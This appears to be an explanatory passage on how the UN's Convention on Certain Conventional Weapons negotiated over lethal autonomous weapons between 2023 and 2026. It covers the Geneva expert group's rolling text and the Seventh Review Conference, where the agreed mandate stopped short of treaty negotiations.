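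### Drafting elements in Geneva

In November 2023 the CCW's members gave the expert group a new task, to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". They explicitly left open what kind of instrument it would be, so supporters of a treaty could treat the elements as a first draft, while the United States and Russia could take part without accepting that there would be a treaty.

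The Netherlands chaired the group from 2024 and worked through a "rolling text", revising it from session to session. Its subjects included the human judgement and control that states should keep over these weapons. In September 2025 Brazil read a statement for 42 countries that called the text a "sufficient basis for negotiations". By 4 September 2026 more than 70 states had taken this position, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots.

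The group held its last two sessions under this mandate in March 2026 and from 31 August to 4 September. Just before the second session, Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal, and Spoljaric again called for a binding instrument (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

The session produced an agreed text, and news reports made it sound like a breakthrough. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report, described it as defining these weapons and as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Dutch foreign minister Tom Berendsen said 128 countries had agreed to it, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

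The CCW has 128 members and the group works by consensus, so "128 countries agreed" probably means only that nobody objected. An agreed description was still progress, since delegates had deleted the chair's description of the weapons entirely in May 2023. But Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, called the September report "heavily watered-down" and wrote that the United States and Russia had weakened the text piece by piece.

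### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's members then met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 for their Seventh Review Conference, which would decide what the expert group did next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed launching negotiations. Deen (2026) reports in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that Guterres asked delegates in a video message to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

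A dispute over observers' rights took up the first day of the conference, as described in Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia had also demanded the removal of observers in May 2023. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. About a dozen wanted to finish one within a year.

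The delegates spent the rest of the week weakening the mandate to win over Russia and the United States. The table is based on Løvold's account of the successive drafts.

| When | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
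| Friday night | Produce an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow allowing him to agree to any negotiations. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors, so who said what is less certain than how the wording changed. The Associated Press gave a similar account of the result in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) and reported that campaigners blamed both powers, but Russia most of all.

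The US position in Geneva had changed less than its allies might have hoped. In 2023 the United States already opposed negotiating a treaty, but said it had supported mandates that let the expert group consider every proposal. That position was easily compatible with talks about elements. Once a clear majority wanted to turn the elements into a binding protocol, the United States had to either accept or resist that step.

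Under the final mandate, the expert group will work on an instrument until 2028. It will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. A single objection could prevent the group from recommending a treaty, even if the instrument is otherwise finished.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that people might see the glass as half empty. She had some grounds for this, because the group previously had to draft only elements and must now draft an instrument by a set date. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, replied that states had merely agreed to keep talking for a fourteenth year. His criticism seems more accurate, because governments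 still have not settled whether they are writing a treaty, which was the main question dividing them in 2022.

The conference also ended any realistic hope of meeting the 2026 deadline. The original appeal was for a finished treaty by then, while the Associated Press described it as a deadline for starting negotiations. States missed both deadlines, and Guterres leaves office at the end of the year.

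Supporters of a treaty could use other procedures. In an August briefing, Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out that if consensus failed, states could make a formal proposal under the convention. Article 8 allows any member to propose a new protocol, and a majority can call a conference to consider it, but the conference would probably still need consensus to adopt anything. Løvold argues that serious governments must now go elsewhere. It is unclear how many would, because the 42 states that declared themselves ready to negotiate in 2025 had asked to do so within the CCW.
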